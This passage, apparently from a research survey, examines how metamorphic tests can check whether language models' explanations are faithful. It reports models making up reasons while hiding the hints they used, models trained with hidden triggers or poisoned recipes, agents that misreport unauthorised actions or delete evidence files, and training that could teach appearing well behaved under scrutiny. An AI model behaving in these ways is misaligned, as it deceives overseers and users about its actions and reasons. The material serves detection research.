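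The judge's verdict also depends on whether it reads the final answer or the chain of thought, because final answers mention hints much less often. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the final answer left out the hint in 67.2% of 10,506 cases. In about four out of five of those, the chain of thought did mention it.

### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Researchers also disagree about what a confirmed omission means. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns that chains of thought may give people a false sense of transparency, especially in high-stakes settings where they are likely to trust a coherent rationale. Zaman and Srivastava reply that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but still faithful. A model carries out many operations in parallel, so any account of its computation in a few sentences has to leave things out.

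One of their arguments comes from asking for more explanations. They generated 128 responses per question, kept those in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. If c of n explanations mention it, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a hint from a professor, the chance for Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16. It stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an answer, more samples made little difference for these models.

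The Gemma result shows that the model can mention the hint, but it gives little evidence about the explanations that don't. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, but someone who received a single explanation would learn nothing about the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with k is evidence of incompleteness, but the same rise would occur if each explanation had any chance above zero of mentioning the hint. They also point to the nearly flat results for the other hints, but a very low chance of mentioning those hints would produce the same pattern.

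Their second argument is stronger. They took the reasoning that a model had written with the hint present and attached it to the question without the hint. In many of their experiments, this still made the hinted answer more likely, though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and wasn't just a justification added afterward. In one example, the reasoning written with the hint left out options, such as glaciers and grasslands, that the model had considered without it. Such an explanation can accurately describe the steps that led to the answer but omit why the model took them.

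However, models sometimes omit a hint and invent other reasons for their answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a summary of the hint experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues, reports that models trained to exploit wrong hints often made up arguments for the wrong answers. In one example, the question is which food or condition raises the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint. Lack of space can't explain the omission, especially as chains of thought that omitted hints tended to be longer than those that mentioned them.

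METR separates the two questions with a strict and a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This response fails the strict definition because it misstates where the numbers came from, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows every major step. Among 21,272 responses where the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed definition.

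Simple hints are different because a model can use them without writing anything down. But *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), which tested eleven models on several types of puzzle, found that the models tended to write out their use of a cue even when they could have decoded it silently. A model can therefore compress a computation into words without leaving out the cue.

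Whether a postcode effect contradicts a model's explanation depends on what the explanation claims. "I declined only because of the debts" rules out an effect of the postcode, whereas "the debts were a concern" leaves room for one. When the wording is unclear, the tester can ask the model directly whether the postcode affected the decision. If the model says it didn't, a clear postcode effect would show that this denial is false, not just that the explanation was incomplete. The denial would be false even if the model made it by habit.

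### Identical runs that disagree

Many apparent violations can be explained by chance alone, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs. If it approves an application in 90% of runs, two runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

| Approval rate for an application | Identical pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
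| 99% | 2% |

Suppose a tester changes the postcode in 1,000 such applications, and 240 pairs get different decisions. The tester then runs 1,000 identical pairs, and 180 disagree. The difference of 60 has a standard error of about 18, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and the postcode probably affects some decisions. McNemar's test can add evidence about the direction of the effect. But chance alone would produce about three quarters of the 240 disagreements, so any one of them is a poor example of the bias.

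The tester has to measure this baseline instead of calculating it from the overall approval rate. If a model approves the same nine applicants out of ten every time and always declines the tenth, its approval rate is also 90%, but its decisions on identical pairs never differ.

Taking the majority decision from several runs helps when the model usually makes the same decision. With five runs per version, the disagreement rate for an application with a 90% chance of approval falls from 18% to 1.7%. For one with a 60% chance, it falls only from 48% to 43%, so close cases remain noisy even with five times as many runs.

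Repeated runs don't remove faulty edits. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 of their initial violations nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. In the sample they had reviewed by hand, 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms failed every time. Keeping only the violations that failed all ten runs would therefore have left the share of real faults at about 60%, almost the same as before.

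This is because each rerun submits the same faulty input. The model's random choices change from run to run, but "apitpul" is still misspelt and the résumé is still missing its bookkeeping experience. Among false alarms due to faulty edits, 46% failed all ten runs. Only 0% to 11% of those due to faulty comparisons did, depending on the type, because the model often worded its reply differently on a rerun and the software then recognised the match. Filtering by reruns therefore removes most comparison errors but makes edit errors a larger share of what remains.

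### When a faulty explanation passes

Because the datasets included correct answers, Cho and colleagues could also measure how often a relation held when the model's original answer was wrong. This happened in about 27% of all tests, compared with about 10% in which the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The figures for the task of naming relations are unreliable because several answers can be correct, but the pattern is the same in the other tasks. In question answering, the relation held for about seven out of eight wrong answers. A model that misunderstands a passage will usually misunderstand a paraphrase in the same way.

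Self-descriptions can also be consistently wrong. Suppose a model cites high debts whenever it declines a loan, only because rejection letters usually do. Debts matter to most lenders, and probably to the model, so lowering them raises the approval rate and the explanation passes. An explanation written by someone who had never seen the model would pass as well. The result is informative only if a plausible but false explanation would have failed, which is why researchers compare a model's account of itself with its account of AI models in general. The tester can also look for unusual claims. Few people would guess that a short time in the job mattered more than heavy debts, so if the model claims this and the claim passes the test, the result is better evidence that the model has described its own decision.

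A relation can also hold because the change being tested barely affects the result for the chosen input. Suppose a favourable postcode multiplies the odds of approval by 1.65. This would raise a 50% chance of approval to about 62%, but a 98% chance to only 98.8%. A tester would need about 250 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first difference at the usual 5% significance level, and over 4,000 to detect the second. Applications close to the boundary are therefore the best to test, although identical runs also disagree most often on them.

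Hint tests have the same weakness when a model ignores the hint, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 85% of the time with many of METR's clues. Familiar data may also hide effects. Cho and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered heavily garbled inputs suspiciously well, probably because they had been trained on the datasets. Similarly, a model tested on loan applications from a public dataset might recall the recorded outcomes and largely ignore the edited details.

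Finally, the test may prompt unusually good behaviour. To get enough usable responses, METR wrote what it calls a rather unnatural prompt that made models rely on the clues, and it worried that this also made them mention the clues more often than usual. Anthropic describes its own hint scenarios as somewhat contrived. In one, the model reads that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer, which is more conspicuous than a postcode on a form. A model that recognises such a scenario as a test might disclose the hint but leave out more ordinary influences. It might also notice two nearly identical applications in the same conversation and take care to treat them equally. Separate sessions and realistic inputs reduce this risk, but a model that passes may still have recognised the test.

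### What the remedies cost

The safeguard against noise that takes the fewest extra runs is to run the unchanged source input a second time for every pair. This raises the number of responses by half and shows how often the model's answers to the same source input differ between runs. If the edit might also make the model more or less consistent, the tester needs to repeat the follow-up too, which doubles the original number of responses. LLMorph's tests take only two or three model calls per source input, so either option is practical for short inputs.

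Checking edits takes more time and discards some good tests. Chen and Besenk used a language model to estimate whether the original sentence implies the edited one and vice versa, and kept the lower score. A second check rejected edits that made the text much less natural. In a sample rated by people, 179 of the 189 edits that passed the first check (94.7%) preserved the correct label. That check also rejected 66 edits that people considered valid, more than a quarter of all the valid ones. Simple rule-based edits took about 0.22 seconds each, while edits written by a language model and then checked took 4.71 seconds.

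An edit can pass the check without preserving the meaning. In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Its scores are within both limits, though many readers would no longer call the sentence positive. The method is also designed for edits that should preserve the meaning. A new postcode changes the meaning on purpose, so the tester has to check instead that nothing else has changed. Arcuschin and colleagues did this by having a model rate each pair.

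A second automated judge is inexpensive. Young paid $48.99 for Claude's verdicts on all 10,276 chains of thought, or about half a cent each. But two judges can make the same mistakes, so some human labels are still necessary. Researchers usually review only the cases that the judge has flagged, which reveals false alarms but not false passes. METR reviewed every response that its judge marked as unfaithful on the harder clues, and Cho and colleagues reviewed only violations.

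Suppose a judge examines 1,000 explanations and reports that 200 omit an influential factor. People check 50 of the 200 and confirm 40, or 80%. If they stopped there, they would estimate 160 omissions. They then check 50 of the remaining 800 and find 5 omissions that the judge missed, or 10%. The estimate becomes

200 × 0.80 + 800 × 0.10 = 240,

with a margin of error of about 70 either way. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 800 explanations that the judge passed, so that is where most of any further human checking should go.

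## What a violation shows about the model's inner workings

When a model denies that the postcode affects its decisions and a sound test finds that it does, the denial is false. But the test doesn't show how the postcode affects the decision or what produced the denial. The denial might come from a process that has access to the real reasons and distorts them, or from one that has no access to them and just produces a typical rejection letter.

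### Agreement between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. An explanation must be consistent with the model's behaviour to be faithful, but consistency isn't enough, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes that happen to agree.

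This objection weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a violation. If consistency is necessary for faithfulness, an explanation that fails a sound test is unfaithful, whatever happens inside the model. The tester still can't conclude that the decision and the explanation came from different parts of the model, because Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the same parameters could produce two contradictory outputs.

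They also compared seven earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows how often three of the models passed six of the tests on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Change | To pass, the answer must | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word into the input | Stay the same, unless the explanation mentions the word | 65% | 52% | 58% |
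| Suggest a wrong answer | Stay the same, unless the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Paraphrase the start of the reasoning | Stay the same | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| Cut the reasoning short | Change | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Change | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | Change | 58% | 18% | 0% |

Depending on the test, Llama 2 7B appears faithful either almost never or about two thirds of the time. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, hardly ever changed its answer in the last five tests, so it got a perfect score where the answer had to stay the same and zero where it had to change. Because these scores reflect only how rarely GPT-2 changed its answer, they are not evidence about its explanations.

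The tests measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that all of them are invalid. The first two are unstated-factor relations. The other four check whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and they require the tester to edit that reasoning, which some APIs don't allow. But someone who reports a single "faithfulness score" from one of these tests could have gotten a very different score from another test.

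### Comparing how the model uses its input

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP that gets somewhat closer to the model's workings. It compares which parts of the input contribute to the answer and which contribute to the explanation:

1. Use SHAP, which hides various parts of the input, to give each input token j a value φⱼ. This is positive if the token makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.
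2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values, φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that long and short outputs are comparable.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation and average the results.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. It is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose an applicant's debts, income and postcode contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the decision, but 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the explanation. The similarity is (0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07) / 0.54 ≈ 0.33. It is low because the decision depends mostly on the postcode, while the explanation depends mostly on the debts.

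The models' average scores were close to zero, between −0.21 and 0.35 on the three tasks in the paper's main results. Llama 2 and Mistral models trained for conversation usually scored higher than the versions without that training, and scores showed no clear relation to model size. CC-SHAP varied much less between repeated runs than the other tests.

CC-SHAP is slow, taking about four minutes per example, and it needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide. Parcalabescu and Frank say that it is still a measure of consistency. Even a true explanation can get a low score. If a model writes "I declined because of the debts and ignored the postcode", the postcode has to influence the wording of the second half, even though it didn't influence the decision.

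### When prediction is enough

Many people who read an explanation don't need to know how the model works. An applicant wants to know whether paying off a loan would lead to approval, and an auditor wants to know which requests a model will refuse. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it helps an outsider predict the model's behaviour. A model that truthfully says it refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" gives a useful explanation, even though its policy is poor. On this view, the auditor wants to measure consistency itself, so the objection is much weaker.

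The reply works only for inputs like those in the test. There is some reason to expect an explanation and a decision to agree on new cases if they have a common cause, but if they come from separate processes, they might agree on every salaried applicant in the sample and disagree about a self-employed one.

An explanation can also predict well while giving the wrong reason. If a model rejects applicants because they live in a district where nearly everyone has heavy debts, the explanation "the debts were too high" will correctly predict most of those rejections. Only applications that separate the two factors, such as one from a debt-free resident, will show the real reason. That reason matters to the resident, to a regulator and to a developer who has to decide what to fix.

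### Separate directions for saying and doing

There is some evidence that separate processes produce a model's self-reports and its behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern, or direction, to a model's internal activity while it runs. If one disposition towards risk governs both what a model says and what it does, a direction that changes one should also change the other.

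They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over before stopping, and in the other, how far to inflate a balloon that might burst. For self-reports, they used a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. They constructed directions in nine ways, which fall into the four groups below. The table gives the median effect of each group as a multiple of the typical variation among random directions. An effect had to exceed about 3.5 to count.

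| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions of people made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't make them take more risks, while directions built from the models' choices changed their risk-taking but not their self-descriptions. Only the task instructions affected both, and much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as being told to flip as many cards as possible. When the researchers removed these cues and other surface features from the directions, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

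The directions that changed behaviour were also nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports. Removing any overlap between the two sets preserved 92% to 102% of their effects. Behavioural directions built from choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they didn't represent a general taste for risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that shifts self-reports with one that shifts behaviour. When both pushed towards the same attitude to risk, self-reports and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, the two moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's weights could therefore make it describe itself as cautious while it takes more risks. The researchers conclude that agreement between a model's statements and its behaviour is weak evidence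 that both have the same cause.

The models' statements and behaviour were somewhat connected. Steering them in opposite directions succeeded less often than steering them in the same direction, by 10 percentage points in Llama and 29 in Ministral. Steering also shows only that an artificial intervention can make statements and behaviour disagree, not that they usually do. A risk questionnaire is about a general disposition, whereas a loan explanation is about a decision that the model has just made and that is still in its context. Explanations of single decisions might be more closely connected to the causes of those decisions, but this experiment didn't test them.

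### Trying the tests on models with known reasons

A researcher can measure how well a relation works by applying it to models whose real reasons are known and counting how many false statements it catches. The clearest such figure is for the unstated-factor relation. Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 biases through secret instructions, and their pipeline caught 34 of them (85%). With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%. The rate could be lower for naturally occurring biases, because instructions in a prompt may produce stronger and simpler biases than training does.

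The version of GPT-4o that Plunkett and colleagues trained to use random weights would be a good model for testing the decisive-factor relation. It made choices for 100 invented characters, each with its own weights for five attributes. One character, Macbeth, always chose between condos that differed in features such as ceiling height. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. The weights inferred from the model's later choices correlated at 0.84 with the intended ones, so the researchers knew fairly well what drove its decisions.

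The original GPT-4o, which had not had this training, gave reports that correlated with the actual weights at only 0.10, compared with 0.54 for the trained model, so guessing from common sense doesn't explain the trained model's accuracy. But at a correlation of 0.54, many reports are still wrong, and testing a relation could expose them. If the model reports that it likes high ceilings when its actual weight is negative, raising the ceiling of one condo should make the model choose it less often, which would violate the relation. Plunkett and colleagues did not run such tests, so their experiment doesn't show how often they would detect a wrong report.

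Other researchers train models to have a hidden behaviour and then try to get the models to report it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used seven such models in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. One answers in French when the prompt contains a rare marker, and another adds a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but gives safe recipes for everything else. Their method, which trains a small add-on that makes the model describe what it learned, detected all seven behaviours. The success rate of an earlier method, Introspection Adapters, ranged from 100% to zero. Where it failed, over 95% of its reports described behaviours that the model didn't have.

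These rates are for methods other than metamorphic testing. The new method needs the model's weights and training data, and the add-on changes the model giving the report. But testers could use the same models to find where metamorphic relations fail. A tester who replaces chicken with salmon in a recipe request might discover the poison. A tester probably wouldn't guess the rare marker, though, so a model that claims always to answer in the user's language would probably pass every test.

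### Ranking the tests themselves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a benchmark for faithfulness tests. They alter a model's beliefs in two ways, producing two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For instance, one version believes Rihanna is a researcher and the other believes she is a lawyer, so both answer "no" when asked "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first version. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which choosing at random would do half the time.

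No test scored above 0.5 on all four tasks with both models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The test that inserts random words scored 0.000 in every case. A simulatability test, which measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict the answer, scored between 0.005 and 0.077.

Ties probably explain most of why those scores fall so far below chance. A test with only two possible verdicts often gives both explanations the same one, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. A test that tied on every comparison would score zero, although its verdicts would be uninformative rather than backwards. Tests that measure how far the model's probabilities move have fewer ties. When Zaman and Srivastava used this measure in the test that replaces the reasoning with dots, its fact-checking score with Qwen rose from 0.008 to 0.824. The same test scored only 0.280 with Gemma, so avoiding ties doesn't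 make it reliable.

The benchmark also depends on whether the model adopted the altered beliefs. In most experiments the researchers supplied the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. On the analogy task, the model assigned the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, which suggests that it kept its old beliefs. CC-SHAP's scores on this task, 0.939 with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen, are therefore hard to interpret.

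The simulatability test had little chance of success, because both explanations imply the same answer to the question. A follow-up question such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" would distinguish them, since the version that treats Rihanna as a lawyer should answer "yes" and the other version should answer "no". The relations for language models base the follow-up input on the explanation in this way, but the benchmark includes no such test.

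### An exact oracle for explanations of another system

For some small problems, software can calculate the right answer exactly. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) studied language models that explain the decisions of a separate system, such as a program that moves a character across a slippery frozen lake. The system follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Model checking examines every situation that can arise and computes the exact probability of reaching the goal from each. The researchers could then check claims that an explanation might contain, such as "going right was the best move" or "the goal was already out of reach".

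The tests covered seven environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a stock market and a dam. On average, Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the tiny Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, below the 51% for random answers. Pass rates varied widely between environments. Qwen3.5 passed 99% of the tests on the river crossing but 59% on scheduling jobs in a workshop, where Gemma 4 did slightly better. Each model answered each question once.

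A model that fails these tests can't reliably explain anyone's decisions in that environment. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, as Gross and Spieker acknowledge, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour, not why a particular policy chose an action. The tests also don't show whether the language model's wording reflects its own reasoning.

The oracle could still help researchers measure how well relations detect mistakes. Mirroring the frozen lake map should swap "left" and "right" in the best move. A researcher could ask a model for the best move on both maps, count the violations, and use the oracle's exact answers to count the mistakes the relation missed. Gross and Spieker did not do this, and none of the studies with known reasons described here gives a detection rate for the decisive-factor, forecast or rewording relations.

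### Training a model to satisfy the relations

A relation that can expose inconsistency can also serve as a training target. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose using relations this way for language models in general. They write a consistency requirement as R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ), which is the form of a metamorphic relation. A developer can reward the model for satisfying it, usually without knowing the correct outputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reward based on the unstated-factor relation, in which a model should mention exactly the factors that change its decision.

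*Self-CTRL* applies the idea to self-descriptions. The model answers a general question about its behaviour and, separately, responds to a specific request. A scoring method checks whether the answer predicts the response. Training can change the self-description to fit the behaviour (explanation training) or the behaviour to fit the self-description (behaviour training).

Pres and colleagues first tried explanation training with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the model learned both to produce realistic flips and to state the probability. For the other half it saw only flips. Consistency training then rewarded it for stating a probability that made its own flips likely. If it produced seven heads in ten flips, for example, a stated probability of 0.7 would have a log-likelihood of

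7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 ≈ −6.11,

compared with −6.93 for a stated probability of 0.5. The more accurate statement gets the higher reward, and nobody has to tell the model the true probability.

The consistency training left out ten coins. On these, the R² between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other coins reached 0.62. The improvement therefore carried over to new coins, and training on the model's own behaviour worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

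The second experiment examined Llama 3.1 8B's stated rules for refusing requests. Llama itself, playing a panel of judges, scored whether its responses followed those rules. Gemini then read each rule and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the rule were accurate. The table shows how often Llama refused them, along with Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), which measures how much explanations help a reader predict answers.

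| | Before training | Explanation training | Both | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when the rule implied refusal | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| NSG | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |

Behaviour training cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 15% to 0.5%, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Some of this training's effect does not depend on self-descriptions. A comparison model, rewarded for good behaviour without reference to any stated rule, matched Gemini's predictions slightly better than the model that had behaviour training.

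### Testing a model that has trained on the test

A violation means the same thing after such training as before, because a statement that contradicts the model's behaviour is still false. A pass is harder to interpret, since the training may have taught the model to satisfy this relation without making its other statements more accurate.

An invented example shows how a model can improve while the test gets worse. Before training, 200 of a model's 1,000 statements are false, and the test catches 160 of them. After training, only 100 are false, but the test catches just 20, because the training removed mainly the errors that it could detect. If true statements always pass, then:

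| | Statements that pass | False statements among them |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 840 | 40 (4.8%) |
| After training | 980 | 80 (8.2%) |

The model makes half as many false statements, but a statement that passes the tests is more likely to be false than before. Someone who counted only violations would think errors had fallen by seven eighths.

The results for behaviour training suggest a similar problem. The model's own judges rated it more consistent, even on types of request absent from training. But its NSG, which depends on Gemini's predictions, fell from −0.09 to −0.29. Pres and colleagues suggest that the stated rules were still vague, so Llama and Gemini interpreted them differently. The trained model satisfied the relation under one judge's interpretation without its rules becoming more useful to another reader.

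Testers can partly solve this by keeping some tests out of training. At a minimum, they can hold back new inputs, which are enough to check whether self-descriptions predict behaviour on similar cases. A different judge and a different family of relations are stronger checks. For example, if a developer has trained a model on the unstated-factor relation, an auditor can ask the model to forecast its decisions instead. Outsiders will find it difficult to choose such tests because they seldom know which relations a developer used. *Self-CTRL* also leaves open whether the improvement would hold up on inputs designed to defeat it, and its method can miss behaviour too rare to appear during training.

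The position paper acknowledges the more serious risk that a model could become consistent by learning a coherent but unsafe policy, such as appearing well behaved under scrutiny. It cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made some deliberately flawed models more inclined to agree with users. Pres and colleagues reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the requirements grow more varied. That is plausible, but it depends on whether the requirements cover the situations where deception would benefit the model.

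Kocielnik and colleagues argue that researchers should judge consistency training by whether it creates a causal link inside the model between its self-reports and its behaviour. Researchers with access to the weights could test for this link by repeating the steering experiment before and after training. If, after training, steering that changes the model's behaviour also starts to change its self-description to match, the training has probably built the link. If the two still change independently, the model has learned to make them agree without giving them a common cause.

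## Applying the relations to agents that take many steps

A loan model returns one decision and one explanation, but an agent asked to fix a bug may read files, edit code and run commands for an hour before it reports what it did. The tester can compare the agent's actions, the state it leaves its environment in (the end state) or its final report. Actions and end states are behaviour, and the report is a self-description.

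### Why two correct runs can differ

Most correct agents would violate a relation that requires the same sequence of actions when a task is reworded. Suppose two runs that have matched so far choose the same next action 98% of the time. The chance that they match for 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so nearly two thirds of pairs will differ even if the input is identical. For 90% of pairs to match, they would have to agree at each step with probability 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8%. Most of the differences are harmless. For example, an agent can usually read two files in either order.

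A tester can check only the actions that an agent's statement covers. If an agent states that it never edits test files, no run should contain such an edit. If it states that it makes a backup before deleting data, the tester only needs to check that a backup comes before any deletion.

Another option is to compare summaries of many runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that reduces each run to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how often it recovered from errors, then uses a statistical test to compare two sets of runs. Bhardwaj reports that this comparison detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while a test of success rates detected none because every run had succeeded. Experiments with planted faults are still in preparation, so it isn't clear how many of these changes a tester would want to know about.

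### Starting both runs from the same state

An agent's actions change files, databases and accounts, so a second run could start from what the first one left behind. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by giving each run its own isolated container with the same files and almost no internet access. Testers can't reset a sent email or a live website this way, so they have to simulate them.

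To test a statement about one step, the tester can save the state just before that step and restart from there. This avoids rerunning the earlier steps and keeps differences in them from affecting the result. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of agents that take unauthorised actions and then misreport them, restarts after the last tool result. It keeps the random seed and everything up to that point the same, and changes only the message that asks for the final report. Some variation can remain even with the same seed, because a different message changes the probabilities of the words that follow.

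Adding a message at the end also avoids Anthropic's restriction on editing anything before an encrypted block of reasoning.

### Comparing end states

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies metamorphic testing to agents and compares end states instead of actions. In one task, the agent must book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the database has one at $500 and one at $300. The agent may search once or several times, but Bob must end up on the $300 flight however the tester words the request.

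The benchmark has 20 tasks in simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Light changes replaced words with synonyms, reformatted dates and reordered requirements. Medium changes also paraphrased the request, added irrelevant details or corrected the instructions partway through. Gupta ran 1,280 episodes (complete attempts at a task) with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, 960 to test rewording and 320 to test particular kinds of tool failure. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the medium changes, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

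Each of these rates comes from 160 episodes, half of them with simulated tool failures such as timeouts. Gemini failed 5 times with the original wording and 19 times with the medium changes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about 3 to 14 percentage points. But each task accounts for eight episodes at each level, so two tasks that always failed after rewording could explain all 14 extra failures. Rewording probably hurt these agents on some tasks, but the experiment is not a reliable basis for estimating the effect on other tasks. Both models are also about two years old.

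ReliabilityBench has an oracle, because its software checks every run against the flight Bob should be on. A tester without one would have to compare the end states of the two runs. This would reveal whether rewording the request had changed the booking, but not whether both runs had booked the same wrong flight. The tester would also have to ignore harmless differences such as booking numbers and timestamps. If two flights tied for cheapest at $300, two correct runs could book different ones, just as two routes can tie for shortest.

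An end state can also hide what an agent did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) put agents in workspaces where a planted file had the same name as a software module, so a program could load the planted code by mistake. The planted code left a marker file when it ran, but some agents then deleted or overwrote the marker. In another run, the agent saved its own report under the marker's name without having run the code. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they had an independent record of file changes.

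### Pass, fail or inconclusive

AgentAssay proposes four families of metamorphic relation for agents:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering the documents or the list of tools does not change the result |
| Perturbation | Slight noise in the input does not change the verdict, and a harder task does not get a higher average score |
| Composition | If the first agent in a chain does its part correctly, the next one usually produces a correct final result |
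| Oracle | The output has the requested format, and running the agent on its own output changes nothing further |

The format check needs only one run, so it is not a metamorphic relation in the sense used here.

Because results vary between runs, AgentAssay repeats each test and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above a threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 85%:

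| Successes | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 (70%) | 56% to 81% | Fail |
| 45 of 50 (90%) | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 (90%) | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 (90%) | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test would have passed the agent after 50 runs, although its true success rate could easily have been 80%. The same rule works for the share of pairs that satisfy a relation, as long as the threshold allows for how often identical runs disagree. AgentAssay can also save runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this took about 22 runs per test instead of a fixed 100.

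Those experiments covered 7,605 runs on five models and cost $227. The runs were short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens per model in the main set, and the results don't include how often any of the four families of relations failed. The experiments therefore show that the software works, but not that the relations find faults in agents.

### Rewording problems for reasoning agents

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, do report results for individual relations. They took 19 problems in subjects such as physics and economics and presented each in eight versions. One was the unchanged problem, and six others kept its meaning: a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts, a longer version, a shorter version, an academic setting and a business setting. The eighth added a contrast with a different scenario, as a deliberate distraction.

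Software scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution. A case counted as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05.

| Model | Stable cases | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |

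The distraction lowered every model's average score, with drops ranging from 0.088 for Qwen3 30B to 0.449 for gpt-oss-120b. De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models were less stable than smaller ones from the same family. In the table, this is true for the Qwen3 models on both measures, the Hermes models on one, and the gpt-oss models on neither.

The scores are a rough guide to whether an answer changed, because two solutions can be very similar as text and still differ in the final number. Each model answered each version once, so some of the changes were probably random. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also have cut off models that reason at length. Despite the title, the models used no tools and took no actions, so the results are about written reasoning and may not carry over to agents that book flights or edit code.

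### Checking agents' reports against logs

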